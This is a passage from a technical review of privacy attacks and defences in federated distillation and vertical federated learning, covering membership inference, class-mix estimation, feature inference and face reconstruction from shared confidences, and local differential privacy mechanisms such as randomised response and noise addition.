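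The publication record for Shi and colleagues' paper marks its results as reproduced, so the figures look sound. It is less clear how well they apply to clients that train more carefully. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) used LiRA to attack models trained with standard measures against overfitting, such as varying the training images and randomly removing connections. These measures made LiRA much less effective without reducing the models' accuracy. Starting from a model already trained on a large public collection weakened the attack further and improved accuracy. A hospital that adapts a well-trained public model would therefore probably leak less than the clients Shi and colleagues attacked.

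Jebreel and Sánchez also questioned how attackers choose their cut-off. Measuring the share of members found at exactly a 1% false positive rate requires knowing which records are members, and a real attacker doesn't. When they set the cut-off using only reference models and assumed that at most 10% of candidates were members, the share of flagged records that were members often fell from nearly 100% to substantially less. The records that LiRA flagged at extremely low false positive rates also changed a good deal from one training run to the next.

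This problem is likely to be worse for distillation-based LiRA. Its reference models all imitate the same client, so they vary less than independent models would, and a score of 0.99 may not correspond to a 1% false positive rate. A server could set the cut-off more reliably by running the attack on records it knows the client doesn't hold, such as newly collected ones.

### Better copies and cheaper attacks

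Researchers copied target models to attack them before the work on federated distillation. Liu and colleagues trained one copy on the target's predictions and saved it after every epoch. They measured the target record's loss on each saved version, because members and non-members with equally low final losses often have different losses earlier in training. On CINIC-10, the attack identified 5.3% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, at least six times as many as the attacks they compared it with. *GLiRA* (2024) combined distillation with LiRA.

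*Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen et al., 2025) explains why copies of the target make good reference models. Independently trained models vary for reasons unrelated to the target, which widens the reference Gaussian. Copies behave more like the target, so their confidences vary less and members stand out more clearly.

The attack also estimates how confident the target would be in a record it had trained on, which the full LiRA test requires and ordinary copies can't provide. The attacker first trains copies to match the target's predictions, giving extra weight to the true class and the most likely wrong one. The attacker then continues training the copies on selected records with their true labels to see how their confidence changes when a record becomes a member. Finally, the attacker compares the target's confidence in a new record with the copies' confidence in that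 record, which they didn't train on, and in similar records that they did.

On Fashion-MNIST, at a false positive rate of 0.001%, the attack found over nine times as many members as the best earlier attack of its kind while using 5% of the computation. Du and colleagues tested it on ordinary classifiers, and it needs labelled data resembling the target's. A federated distillation server has such data only if the public inputs are labelled and similar to the clients' records. Still, Shi and colleagues' low figures on Fashion-MNIST may underestimate what a better attack could achieve.

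In January 2026, an attack appeared that needs confidences but no reference models. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026), in *Res-MIA*, repeatedly blur an image by halving its resolution and enlarging it again. After five halvings, a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels becomes a single flat colour. They expected confidence to fall faster for members, because overfitted models rely more on fine detail in images they trained on. Their score is the average drop in confidence per step:

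$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(f(x_{k-1}) - f(x_k)\right) = \frac{f(x_0) - f(x_K)}{K}$$

Here $f(x_k)$ is the model's confidence, after $k$ steps, in the class it predicted for the original image. The intermediate terms cancel, so the attacker needs only two predictions, one for the original and one for the flat colour.

Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki attacked a model that ten clients had trained with FedAvg on CIFAR-10. Their attack's area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.88, compared with 0.75 for an attack that thresholds the loss. A server in federated distillation could run the same attack by adding two public inputs per suspected record. But the attack wrongly flagged 19% of non-members when it found 80% of members. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidates were members, about 4% of the records it flagged would be members. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki did not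 report how many members the attack finds at a 1% false positive rate.

### When the record is not among the public inputs

All the attacks on federated distillation described so far work best when the server can ask for a prediction on the suspected record. A server that can't do this can either train a copy of the client's model and query that, as Wan and colleagues did, or look for traces of the record in the client's predictions on other inputs.

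Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, showed that a model's predictions on other data can carry traces of the records it trained on. They studied ordinary distillation, in which a teacher model trains on private records and a student model learns from the teacher's predictions on other data. They removed near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 so that the student's images would not repeat the teacher's. In one attack, the attacker saw only the teacher's predictions on the student's images, and none on the record being tested.

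The attacker trained 4,000 models on data like the teacher's, some with the target record and some without, and compared their predictions on the student's images. For each target record, it kept the ten images whose predictions differed most between the two groups of models. It used each image's score for the target's class rather than the image's own class, because the record's influence is clearest there. It then combined the ten images' likelihood ratios into one score.

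One target was a photograph of a red parrot, labelled "bird". Using a teacher's predictions on ten other images, the attack could tell with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on the parrot. Only two of the ten images showed birds. Most of the others had similar red colours, and teachers that had trained on the parrot gave them slightly higher confidence for "bird". Across all records, the attack identified 0.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, which is ten times what guessing would achieve but still very few members. For some records, though, it was almost as accurate as an attack that could query the teacher about the record directly.

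The setting is close to federated distillation, where the server receives a client's predictions on thousands of public inputs in each round. The attacker doesn't need to control those inputs, and the client can't prevent the attack by withholding predictions on its own records. However, the attack requires thousands of models trained on data like the client's, which takes a lot of computation and is especially difficult under label skew. The risk is higher if some public inputs closely resemble private records. When Jagielski and colleagues put the near-duplicates back, the attack became more accurate for the affected records.

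### What other clients can learn

Combining the predictions weakens the signal that reaches other clients. Suppose that ten clients upload logits, the server takes a plain average, and the values for a record follow the earlier worked example. The target client's 3.48 is 2.48 standard deviations above the mean of 1. When it is averaged with the values from nine clients that did not train on the record, the expected result is about 1.25. Averaging also reduces the standard deviation to 0.32, so the result is only about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. More than a fifth of non-members would have a value at least that high.

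Researchers have nevertheless reported attacks that other clients can carry out. Shi and colleagues summarised three:

| Attack | Who attacks | Extra data the attacker needs | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-Leaks (2022) | A client | None | Up to 75%, CIFAR-100 |
| MIA-FedDL (2023) | A client | A dataset for training shadow models | 67.0%, CIFAR-100 |
| GradDiff (2024) | A client or the server | A dataset for training shadow models | 67.06% and 79.07% on two systems, CIFAR-10 |

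In FD-Leaks, a malicious client uses its own model as the shadow model. Because it knows which records that model trained on, it can train a classifier to recognise training records from predictions, much as Shokri and colleagues did. It then applies the classifier to predictions on records it suspects other clients trained on. The attack needs no extra data, but it works only if the attacker's model behaves like its victims' models, which is less likely the more their data differ.

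MIA-FedDL instead trains shadow models on a separate dataset, which needs to resemble the victims' private data. An attacker would rarely know enough about the private data to ensure this. Shi and colleagues thought this requirement so unrealistic that they did not use MIA-FedDL or GradDiff as baselines for their own attacks.

Wang, Wu and Guan (2024), in *GradDiff*, used gradients to detect members. They also designed an active version, GradDrift, in which the attacker modifies the target model so that it reveals more. Their attacks had better precision and recall than earlier ones on three datasets. But computing a gradient requires a model's weights, so the attacker needs the target model or a copy of it. The systems they attacked, FedGen and FedDistill, also differ from the three that Shi and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues' 79.07% on FedDistill is therefore weak evidence of what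 a client could learn from averaged predictions on public inputs.

All the figures in the table are average accuracies, so they don't show whether any of these attacks can identify particular people. The calculation for ten clients suggests that identifying them would be difficult in a large federation.

### What passes into models trained on predictions

People outside the federation may see even less than the other clients do, because they may have access only to a finished model that learned from the clients' predictions. Several proposals for protecting privacy use distillation because this student model never trains on the private records. Attacking the student can't reveal more than attacking its teacher could, because the student learned about the private records only through the teacher.

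A student can still reveal nearly as much as its teacher about some records. Jagielski and colleagues ran LiRA against students, using reference models that had gone through the same two stages of training. Distillation made the attack less accurate on average. But for the 5% of records that it protected least, accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 5 on shopping records and 4 on hospital records. Records that were easy to identify from the teacher tended to be easy to identify from the student. Attacking the student worked better than analysing the teacher's predictions directly, probably because training the student combines traces scattered across many predictions.

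This finding is compatible with distillation-based LiRA, which relies on students failing to copy a teacher's memorised records, because students copy memorisation only partly. Jagielski and colleagues could identify some members from the memorisation that students copied, while Shi and colleagues could detect others from the difference between teacher and student. A server that holds both the client's prediction and the student copies can use that difference, but an outsider who sees only a student has to rely on the memorisation it copied.

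Reducing the temperature from 4 to 0.1 cut the share of members found at a 0.1% false positive rate by a factor of about four, with little change in student accuracy. Low temperatures concentrate nearly all the probability on one class, leaving less information in the rest of the vector.

Distilled language models also leak information about their teacher's training data. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (August 2025), Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues tested six ways of training a small language model from a larger one. They trained each teacher on 5,500 private instruction-and-answer examples and each student on a separate 5,500, then ran seven membership inference attacks. Students from every method leaked, and the area under the ROC curve for the strongest attacks ranged from 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the method.

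The leak was much smaller at low false positive rates. At a 1% false positive rate, the seven attacks found on average 18% of the private examples when the teacher was the largest GPT-2 model and 37% when it was a model from the OPT family. Against the students, they found on average about 1.6% and 1.8%, barely above the 1% expected from guessing. Distillation therefore removed most of the attacks' ability to identify particular examples, although the ROC figures still look high.

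Zhang and colleagues also tested whether students inherit memorised text, by giving the models the beginning of private examples and checking whether they completed them word for word. Students reproduced 11.35% of the examples that their teachers had memorised, without having trained on any of them. A test for one kind of leakage can miss the other, because students reproduced examples most often in classification and in questions answered from a supplied text, while membership inference worked better on creative writing and brainstorming.

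## How confidences reveal labels, attributes and images

Membership inference starts with a record the attacker already has, but confidences can also reveal new information, such as the mix of classes in a client's data, a missing field in a person's record, or roughly what a person looks like.

### Estimating a client's mix of classes

To estimate a client's class mix, the server needs no suspected records and no reference models. Shi and colleagues describe an attack with three steps:

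1. The server picks a batch of public inputs with equal numbers from every class.
2. It turns the client's logits for each input into a confidence vector.
3. It averages these vectors and takes the result as the client's class mix.

In symbols, with $D$ for the batch and $z(x)$ for the client's logits on input $x$, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathrm{softmax}(z(x))$$

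Shi and colleagues repeated this over ten rounds and averaged the results to smooth out fluctuations.

The attack works because a classifier learns how common each class is as well as what its members look like. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $y$ given input $x$ is proportional to $\Pr(x \mid y)\Pr(y)$, and the second factor is the class's share of the training data. Suppose an image's features are four times as common among horses as among cats. A model trained on equal numbers of both should give the image 0.8 for horse and 0.2 for cat. If the training data had four cats for every horse, the two ratios would cancel and each class would get 0.5.

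Shi and colleagues saw this effect in a model they trained on a subset of CIFAR-10 with too many cats and trucks. On 500 test images of horses, its average confidence was 0.57 for horse, 0.22 for cat and 0.07 for truck. Cats look somewhat like horses, which may explain part of the 0.22, but trucks don't look like horses. The model also gave cat and truck extra probability on images of the other classes. Averaging the confidences over a balanced batch largely evens out the effects of resemblances between classes and leaves the excess for the classes that were common in training.

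The estimate therefore depends on the model being unsure or wrong. A perfect classifier would put all its confidence on the right class, so its average over a balanced batch would give every class an equal share, whatever it had trained on. Clients in federated distillation are far from perfect. A client training alone on CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven classes reached 46% test accuracy. A client that has seen only cats and trucks gives almost all its confidence to those two classes, so its average comes close to the true class mix of its training data.

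The table shows the results for DS-FL on CIFAR-10. The random guess is a mix of classes drawn at random for each client. The last two columns give the largest error in the guessed share of any one class.

| Dirichlet parameter | KL divergence, attack | KL divergence, random guess | Largest error, attack | Largest error, random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (nearly even) | 0.01 | 0.42 | 3 points | 13 points |
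| 1 (moderate skew) | 0.10 | 0.66 | 11 points | 20 points |
| 0.1 (strong skew) | 0.11 | 1.93 | 16 points | 57 points |

A random mix is a weak baseline because an attacker with no information would do better by guessing equal shares for every class. If the clients' mixes follow the Dirichlet distribution exactly, that guess has an average divergence of about 0.05 at a parameter of 10 and 0.53 at a parameter of 1. The attack therefore improves little on guessing equal shares when classes are nearly even, and a great deal when they are moderately skewed. With CIFAR-100 as the public set, the divergence for nearly even clients was 0.05 to 0.07, no better than guessing equal shares. At moderate skew it was 0.10 for DS-FL, so the attack still worked there even though the public inputs were unrelated.

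With an error of 16 points on one class, the server can still recognise a clinic that treats mostly hepatitis C, but it cannot detect whether a rare diagnosis occurs there. The ranking of the classes was generally correct even where the estimated shares were inaccurate.

FedMD leaked less than DS-FL, with a divergence of 0.64 compared with 0.14 at strong skew on shopping records. As with membership inference, initial training on the labelled public data gave FedMD's clients some protection. FedMD's advantage nearly disappeared when the public inputs came from CIFAR-100. At moderate skew, DS-FL leaked more when the public inputs were doubled to 10,000, which lowered the divergence from 0.10 to 0.07, and when local training was raised from two epochs to six, which lowered it from 0.15 to 0.09. Like co-op LiRA, the attack worked about equally well in every round.

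A client can limit membership inference to some extent by withholding predictions on its own records, but its predictions on all other inputs still reveal its class mix.

### Solving for a hidden field

In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different columns of data about the same people, unlike the clients in federated distillation, who hold the same kinds of information about different people. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, use the example of a bank and a fintech company. The bank knows each customer's age and income and which credit card applications deserved approval. The fintech company knows the customers' deposits and how often they shop online. Together they train a model to judge applications. When a new customer applies, each party computes its part of the score, a secure protocol combines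 the parts, and the bank receives only the confidence vector.

The confidence vector can reveal the fintech company's data even if the model has memorised nothing. No one has trained on the new applicant's record, but its hidden fields were used to calculate the confidences. Federated distillation doesn't have this particular problem, since everyone already sees the public inputs in full.

Luo and colleagues assume that the bank knows all the model's weights, including those for the fintech company's columns, because it has to check the model and explain its decisions. Take a logistic regression with one hidden field and all fields scaled from 0 to 1:

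$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = 2 \times \text{income} + 4 \times \text{deposit} - 2$$

Here $v$ is the model's confidence that the bank should approve. The bank knows that the applicant's income is 0.5 and receives $v = 0.802$, which makes the left side 1.4. This one confidence gives the bank one equation with one unknown, $1.4 = 1 + 4 \times \text{deposit} - 2$, so it can work out that the deposit is 0.6.

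Now suppose that the fintech company also contributes a spending field with a weight of 2, and that the bank receives the same confidence. The equation becomes

$$4 \times \text{deposit} + 2 \times \text{spending} = 2.4$$

which has many solutions. But spending lies between 0 and 1, so the deposit must lie between 0.1 and 0.6. The bank can't name the figure, yet it can rule out two fifths of the possible range at the top and another tenth at the bottom.

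The bank gets $c-1$ equations from a model with $c$ classes, because the logarithm of the ratio of two softmax confidences equals the difference between their logits. If there are at most $c-1$ hidden fields, the bank can normally recover them all. In a three-class example by Luo and colleagues, the bank estimates a deposit of 8,000 as 8,011.8 and 3 online purchases as 3.046, with errors only from rounding. On a real 11-class dataset for diagnosing faults in electric drives, their attack recovered ten hidden fields exactly.

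### When there are more unknowns than equations

If the equations have many solutions, the attacker has to choose one. Luo and colleagues take the solution with the smallest overall size, which in the example is a deposit of 0.48 and spending of 0.24. *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Rassouli, Varasteh and Gündüz, 2022) shows that this is often a poor choice. If the true values are 0.3 and 0.6, the smallest solution has a mean squared error of 0.081, while ignoring the confidence and guessing 0.5 for both fields gives an error of 0.025.

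Rassouli and colleagues get a smaller error by choosing the solution closest to 0.5 in every field, which here is a deposit of 0.38 and spending of 0.44, with an error of 0.016. They proved that this estimate is never worse than the blind guess, and that a refined version, which estimates the middle of the set of possible solutions, is on average at least as good. On three of their four datasets, the blind guess beat Luo and colleagues' attack in most settings.

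Decision trees need a different attack. A tree applies a series of tests to the fields and ends in a class. The bank can discard every path that contradicts its own columns or ends in a class other than the predicted one. In an example by Luo and colleagues, this leaves one path out of five, which shows that the applicant's deposit is above 5,000.

For neural networks, the attacker trains a generator over many predictions:

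1. The generator receives the bank's own fields for an applicant, plus some random numbers, and proposes values for the hidden fields.
2. The bank runs the joint model on its own fields and the proposed ones.
3. It compares the result with the real confidence vector and adjusts the generator to reduce the difference.

The generator never sees a true value of a hidden field. It works because the fields are correlated, and its proposals have to fit both the bank's columns and the confidences of thousands of applicants. Luo and colleagues tested it on bank marketing data with 40% of the fields hidden and a logistic regression as the joint model. Its error was 0.12, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. Rassouli and colleagues point out that always guessing 0.5 would lower the baseline error by 0.083, to about 0.16. The attack still does better than that, but by a smaller margin. Without the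 bank's own fields as input, the generator's error was 0.17, so the confidences alone gave it little information. Fields closely tied to what the bank already knows, as deposits are to income, are therefore the most exposed.

The bank may not need the weights either. Rassouli and colleagues considered a single hidden field whose weight and constant term are unknown but have the same sign. The bank subtracts its own contribution from each score, assigns 1 to the applicant with the largest remainder and 0 to the one with the smallest, and places everyone else in proportion between them. With enough applicants, some true values will be close to 0 and others to 1, so the error shrinks towards zero. When the two signs differ and the remainders fall on both sides of zero, the bank can't tell a value *x* from 1 − *x*. With several hidden fields, attackers usually need outside data. *A Survey of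 Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) describes an attack that trains a stand-in for the other party's model on such data and then attacks the stand-in.

A bank that knows the weights can carry out the attack without the exact confidence scores. In *Privacy Against Agnostic Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2023), the attacker estimated the scores with its own model, and the attack still performed well. A few dozen real scores improved the estimates. This limits what any defence can achieve by changing the confidences alone.

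### Defences for vertical federated learning

The simplest defence is to round the confidences. Luo and colleagues found that rounding to one decimal place made equation solving worse than random guessing, while rounding to three decimal places had little effect. The effect also depends on the scores. Rounding (0.867, 0.084, 0.049) gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.0), and equation solving then needs the logarithm of 0.1/0, which has no finite value. Rounding 0.802 to 0.8 in the example above changes the estimated deposit only from 0.600 to 0.597. The generator attack was almost unaffected, because rounded scores keep the overall pattern.

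Luo and colleagues rejected differential privacy for this setting. The sensitive input is the applicant's record, so the guarantee would require roughly the same prediction for any applicant, which would make the model useless. This objection is strongest for small privacy budgets, because a larger budget would let predictions differ more but would also weaken the privacy guarantee.

Rassouli and colleagues propose a defence that leaves the confidences unchanged, for cases where the bank needs them to rank applicants. The fintech company secretly transforms its data before training, for instance by replacing each value $x$ with $1-x$. In the first example, the model would learn a weight of −4 for the deposit and a constant of 2 instead of −2, hence the substitution would change no prediction. The confidence is still 0.802:

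$$1.4 = 2 \times 0.5 - 4 \times x + 2$$

The bank solves the equation and infers a deposit of 0.4, when the real value is 0.6. The defence fails if the bank learns of the substitution, and it does little for values near 0.5. A bank that knows the typical deposit could also work out which of the two values is more plausible.

Their other defence shifts the logits in the direction that most disturbs the attacker's equations, then raises the top class's logit if necessary to keep the decision the same. In one of the two versions, the shift depends only on the weights, the top class and a chosen size. A bank that knows the weights and learns the size could subtract the shift.

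*PRIVEE* (Madabushi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) adds randomness to the confidences while preserving the order of all the classes. In the simplest version, the coordinator multiplies each confidence by a random factor, with larger factors for higher-ranked classes. With three classes and a noise scale of 1, the top class gets a factor between 1.67 and 2. If its confidence is 0.867 and the factor is 1.8, the bank sees 1.56 and can conclude only that the confidence was between 0.78 and 0.94. The top class never changes, so accuracy stays the same. By contrast, differentially private noise with a budget of 0.5 reduced accuracy by 64 points on MNIST and 11 on a dataset of adults' incomes.

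The method has no differential privacy guarantee, and repeated queries weaken its protection. The smallest of many releases for the same applicant approaches 0.867 times 1.67, so dividing it by 1.67 recovers the original confidence of 0.867. Madabushi and colleagues therefore recommend limiting queries. They report reconstruction errors up to 30 times as large as under the strongest competing defence, but very large errors are hard to interpret. For fields scaled from 0 to 1, always guessing 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.25. An attack with a larger error has failed, and a sensible attacker would ignore its output.

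### Reconstructing faces from paired logits

Images are harder to recover in federated distillation, because the server has neither the client's weights nor a prediction on the private photograph. Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023) nevertheless reconstructed faces using only logits on public inputs, in *Breaching FedMD*. Their server follows the protocol and only does extra computation on what it receives, although they call it malicious.

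Each class in the experiments is a person. The clients hold ordinary photographs of 200 people, and the server tries to learn what these people look like. The public set contains ordinary photographs of other people and less sensitive pictures of people including the 200. Depending on the dataset, the less sensitive pictures show the 200 wearing masks, blurred or at a younger age.

The attack on one client has four steps:

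1. The server trains its own classifier on the public set.
2. It trains an inversion network on the ordinary public photographs. For each one, the network receives two confidence vectors, the server's and the client's, and learns to reproduce the photograph.
3. For each target person, the server constructs the pair of vectors that it would expect from a private photograph and feeds it to the network.
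4. It adjusts the network so that the resulting face stays close to a rough prior image, such as a masked photograph with the mask removed by another network.

The pairing matters in the third step. The client has trained on the person's ordinary photographs and should recognise them with confidence. The server has seen only the masked ones and should be much less sure. If both models were confident, the input would probably resemble a public picture. The server therefore looks for a face that the client recognises and its own model doesn't. Takahashi and colleagues give the client's vector a 1 for the target person and 0 for everyone else. In the server's vector, the target gets

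$$\frac{e^{1/\alpha}}{J - 1 + e^{1/\alpha}}$$

where $J$ is the number of people and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the attack favours uncertainty. With their $\alpha$ of 5 and 1,000 people, this is 0.0012, against 0.0010 for each of the others, so the server's vector is almost uniform. Using the pair instead of the client's vector alone raised the success rate against FedMD from 55.5% to 70.0% on blurred photographs, and by smaller amounts on the other two datasets.

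Takahashi and colleagues counted a reconstruction as successful if it resembled the average private photograph of the right person more than any other target's average or any public average. The table gives the success rate with ten clients. FedGEMS is a variant of FedMD with a larger model on the server.

| Public pictures of the targets | FedMD | DS-FL | FedGEMS | FedMD, earlier attack without pairs |
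|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 79.0% | 15.5% | 71.5% | 10.0% |
| Blurred | 74.5% | 62.5% | 20.0% | 7.0% |
| Younger | 63.5% | 15.0% | 26.5% | 0.0% |

These rates are far above chance, but the attacker already knows who the targets are and, in FedMD and FedGEMS, holds labelled pictures of them. The prior images also account for some of the success. When Takahashi and colleagues gave the prior its largest weight, success on masked photographs reached 100%. The prior images already had a structural similarity of 0.92 to the private photographs (1 means identical), so much of each face came from public pictures. For the younger faces, where the similarity was 0.48, the same weight cut success against FedMD to 2%.

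Results without the prior are better evidence of what the logits leak. Without it, the attack against FedMD succeeded for 76.5% of people with masked pictures, 70.0% with blurred ones and 65.5% with younger ones. These figures also depend on a public set that contains the same people. Using a smaller public set and more target people lowered success on younger faces from 63.5% to 47.4% and had less effect on the other two datasets.

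Sharing weights would have revealed more than sharing confidences. An attack on the gradients of FedAvg clients that used no prior images succeeded for 85.5% of people in the masked dataset, 95% in the blurred one and 98.5% in the one with younger faces. The clients all used a very small network with a single convolutional layer, so these rates may not hold for larger models.

### One record or the whole dataset

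The attack on FedMD produces a typical image of a class, not a copy of any photograph, so whether it harms someone depends on what the classes are. If a class is a person, the typical image is that person's face, but a typical image of melanoma reveals little about any patient.

These leaks differ in how much they depend on a single record in the client's training data. Membership depends on one record by definition. Deleting one record of 4,000 shifts a class's share by at most 0.025 percentage points, so the class mix an attacker infers would hardly change. An attacker who can reconstruct a face from twenty photographs of one person could probably still do so if the client deleted one of them, but not if it deleted all twenty. The hidden deposit in the bank example belongs to an applicant who need not be in any training set, so deleting training records would not protect it.

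A formal privacy guarantee that hides any one training record can still leave the proportion of each class in a clinic's data exposed. It also protects a person with twenty photographs in the training data much less than a person with one.

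## The view that clients should randomise every prediction

Clients can hide their class mix as well as individual records by randomising their predictions before upload, so that the server never learns for certain what a client's model predicted. Local differential privacy limits how much the probability of sending any given message can differ between any two possible sets of predictions. Every private dataset leads to some set of predictions, so the limit also applies to any two datasets, even two with no records in common. A clinic full of hepatitis C patients and a clinic with none would send any given message with probabilities that differ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

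Clients don't have to trust the server for this to work, and an attacker who later breaks into the server finds only randomised messages.

The protection also doesn't depend on the attacker's method, including how many reference models the attacker trains or which records it adds to the public inputs. If an attack wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members, it can find at most $e^{\varepsilon}$% of members, which is 2.7% with a budget of 1 for everything a client sends. Distillation-based LiRA found about 36% of members in DS-FL, where clients send their predictions unperturbed.

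Supporters randomise predictions instead of weights because there are fewer predictions to protect. A privacy budget of 5 divided among the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18 leaves about 0.0000005 for each. Sun and Lyu report that an earlier attempt by Bhowmick and colleagues to train large models with local noise on the weights took more than 200 rounds and a budget of 500 on MNIST and 5,000 on CIFAR-10. Budgets this large give no meaningful privacy guarantee. *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models* (2025) also found that enough noise to stop membership inference made the models considerably less useful.

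But an ordinary round of federated distillation still involves too many predictions. FedMD's clients report on 5,000 inputs, so a privacy budget of 5 leaves 0.001 for each prediction, and a label randomised at that level is almost pure chance. The approach works only if clients send far fewer predictions and many clients take part.

### Randomised response

Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 for sensitive survey questions that people tend to answer evasively. Each respondent gives the true answer with a known probability and a false one otherwise. No single answer is then incriminating, but the researcher can still estimate how common each true answer is.

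Yang and colleagues describe the version for more than two answers, which suits hard labels. Suppose there are $C$ classes. The client reports its model's top class with probability $p$ and each other class with probability $q$. The server is most likely to see a particular label if it is the client's true one, and least likely if it isn't, so the guarantee requires $p/q \le e^{\varepsilon}$. Setting the ratio to this limit keeps as much information as the budget allows. Since the probabilities must sum to one, $p + (C-1)q = 1$, which gives

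$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + C - 1}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon} + C - 1}$$

With ten classes and a privacy budget of 1, the client reports the true label 23.2% of the time and each other label 8.5% of the time, so more than three quarters of its reports are false.

### Removing the bias

If the server simply counted these reports, it would see every class mix as much more even than it is. Suppose that 70% of the clients' models classify a public input as a horse. The expected share of "horse" reports is $0.7 \times 0.232 + 0.3 \times 0.085$, or only 18.8%. Because the server knows $p$ and $q$, it can reverse the calculation. If $r_c$ is the share of clients that reported class $c$, the estimate of the true share is

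$$\hat{f}_c = \frac{r_c - q}{p - q}$$

For a reported share of 18.8%, this gives 70% again. The estimate is correct on average and uses none of the privacy budget because it is post-processing.

The correction also magnifies the randomness, since dividing by $p - q = 0.147$ makes every chance fluctuation almost seven times as large. For a class that hardly any client's model predicted, the standard deviation of the estimate with $n$ clients is

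$$\sqrt{\frac{C - 2 + e^{\varepsilon}}{n\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2}}$$

The table gives this value for ten classes, where a report carrying no information would name the true label 10% of the time.

| Budget per prediction | True label reported | Standard deviation, 10 clients | Standard deviation, 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 9.07 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 23.2% | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 45.1% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
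| 5 | 94.3% | 0.03 | 0.003 |

A class's true share lies between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.60 makes the estimate nearly useless. With ten clients and a budget of 1, each additional report of a class raises its estimated share by 0.68. The estimate is −0.58 if no client reports the class, 0.10 with one report, 0.78 with two and 1.46 with three. The server can set negative values to zero and rescale the rest to sum to one, but this only makes the estimates look more reasonable.

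The server may need only the most common class, which is easier to estimate. Even if all ten clients' models agree on the label, each of the nine wrong classes has about a 28% chance of getting at least as many reports as the right one. With 100 clients in full agreement, that chance falls to about 0.5%. If the clients' models disagree, the server needs more participants to be as reliable.

Freire and colleagues put federations of institutions at 2 to about 100 participants and federations of devices at a thousand or more. At a budget of 1 per prediction, randomised response therefore suits phones much better than hospitals. Quadrupling the number of clients only halves the error, so a small budget requires far more clients. At 0.001 per prediction, the share each prediction gets when the budget is split across 5,000 inputs, the server would need about 2.5 billion clients to match the accuracy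 that 1,000 clients reach at a budget of 1.

The error grows with the number of classes. With 100 classes and a budget of 1, the standard deviation for 1,000 clients rises from 0.06 to 0.18. Yang and colleagues describe an alternative, optimised unary encoding, in which the client sends one bit per class. The bit for the true class is 1 with probability one half, and every other bit is 1 with probability $1/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. The error of this encoding does not depend on the number of classes. At a budget of 1, it is 0.06 for 1,000 clients, which makes the encoding the more accurate choice from eleven classes upwards. However, each prediction takes $C$ bits instead of a single class number.

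### Noise on a confidence vector

Randomised response discards everything except the top class. A client that wants to share its whole confidence vector can instead add random noise to each value. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most the output can change when the input changes. *Evaluation of Differential Privacy Mechanisms on Federated Learning* gives the standard rule for Laplace noise, which is drawn from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero. The noise scale must equal the sensitivity, measured as the sum of absolute changes, divided by $\varepsilon$.

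Two confidence vectors can differ by at most 2 in this measure. The extreme case is (1, 0, 0) against (0, 1, 0), where one value falls by 1 and another rises by 1. The client therefore sends

$$\tilde{f}(x)_c = f(x)_c + \mathrm{Lap}\!\left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

for each class. At a budget of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.83. Adding it to the skin-lesion vector (0.947, 0.047, 0.006) could easily produce (−1.2, 3.1, 0.4). The bound of 2 holds only after softmax. Raw logits have no upper limit, so a client that shares logits must first clip them to a fixed range and set the noise by the width of that range.

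This noise averages to zero, so the server's average is unbiased if it averages the noisy vectors before adjusting them. If each client first clipped its values to between 0 and 1, the errors would no longer cancel, and small probabilities would come out too large. With Laplace noise, the error in the average is 0.89 for ten clients and 0.09 for 1,000. With randomised response and ten clients, the error is 0.60 for a class that no model predicted and 0.91 for a class that every model predicted. Both methods therefore need many clients. Laplace noise lets the server estimate the average confidence, including for lower-ranked classes, which a vote on hard labels can't provide when all the models agree on the top class.

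Gaussian noise follows a similar rule but measures sensitivity by straight-line distance. For two confidence vectors this is at most $\sqrt{2}$. *Latent Information Sharing for Accelerating Federated Learning* (2026), whose clients share activations (a network's intermediate outputs), gives the usual formula for the standard deviation:

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

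Here $\Delta$ is the sensitivity, and $\delta$ is a small allowance in the guarantee. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the formula gives a noise standard deviation of 6.9 for a confidence vector, which is more than necessary. Balle and Wang published an exact condition in 2018, and *Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks* (2026) uses it to choose the smallest permissible noise, which is 5.3 for the same vector.

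That is still almost twice the Laplace noise, so Gaussian noise is a poor choice for a single prediction. When a client protects several predictions with one budget, the Laplace noise grows in proportion to the number of predictions and the Gaussian noise only with its square root, so the Gaussian noise is smaller for four or more predictions. For 5,000 inputs at a total budget of 1, the standard deviation is about 14,000 for Laplace noise and 370 for Gaussian noise, both far larger than the probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1.

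### PrivateKT

In *Differentially private knowledge transfer for federated learning*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2023) designed PrivateKT around this problem. Their clients report on only a handful of public inputs per round, and the server tries to choose inputs from which it will learn most. Unlike FedMD, PrivateKT has a global model, which every client downloads and trains. Only the upload consists of predictions. A round has six steps:

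1. The server sends its model and $K$ public inputs to the clients, and selects a group of clients to take part.
2. Each selected client trains the model on its private records.
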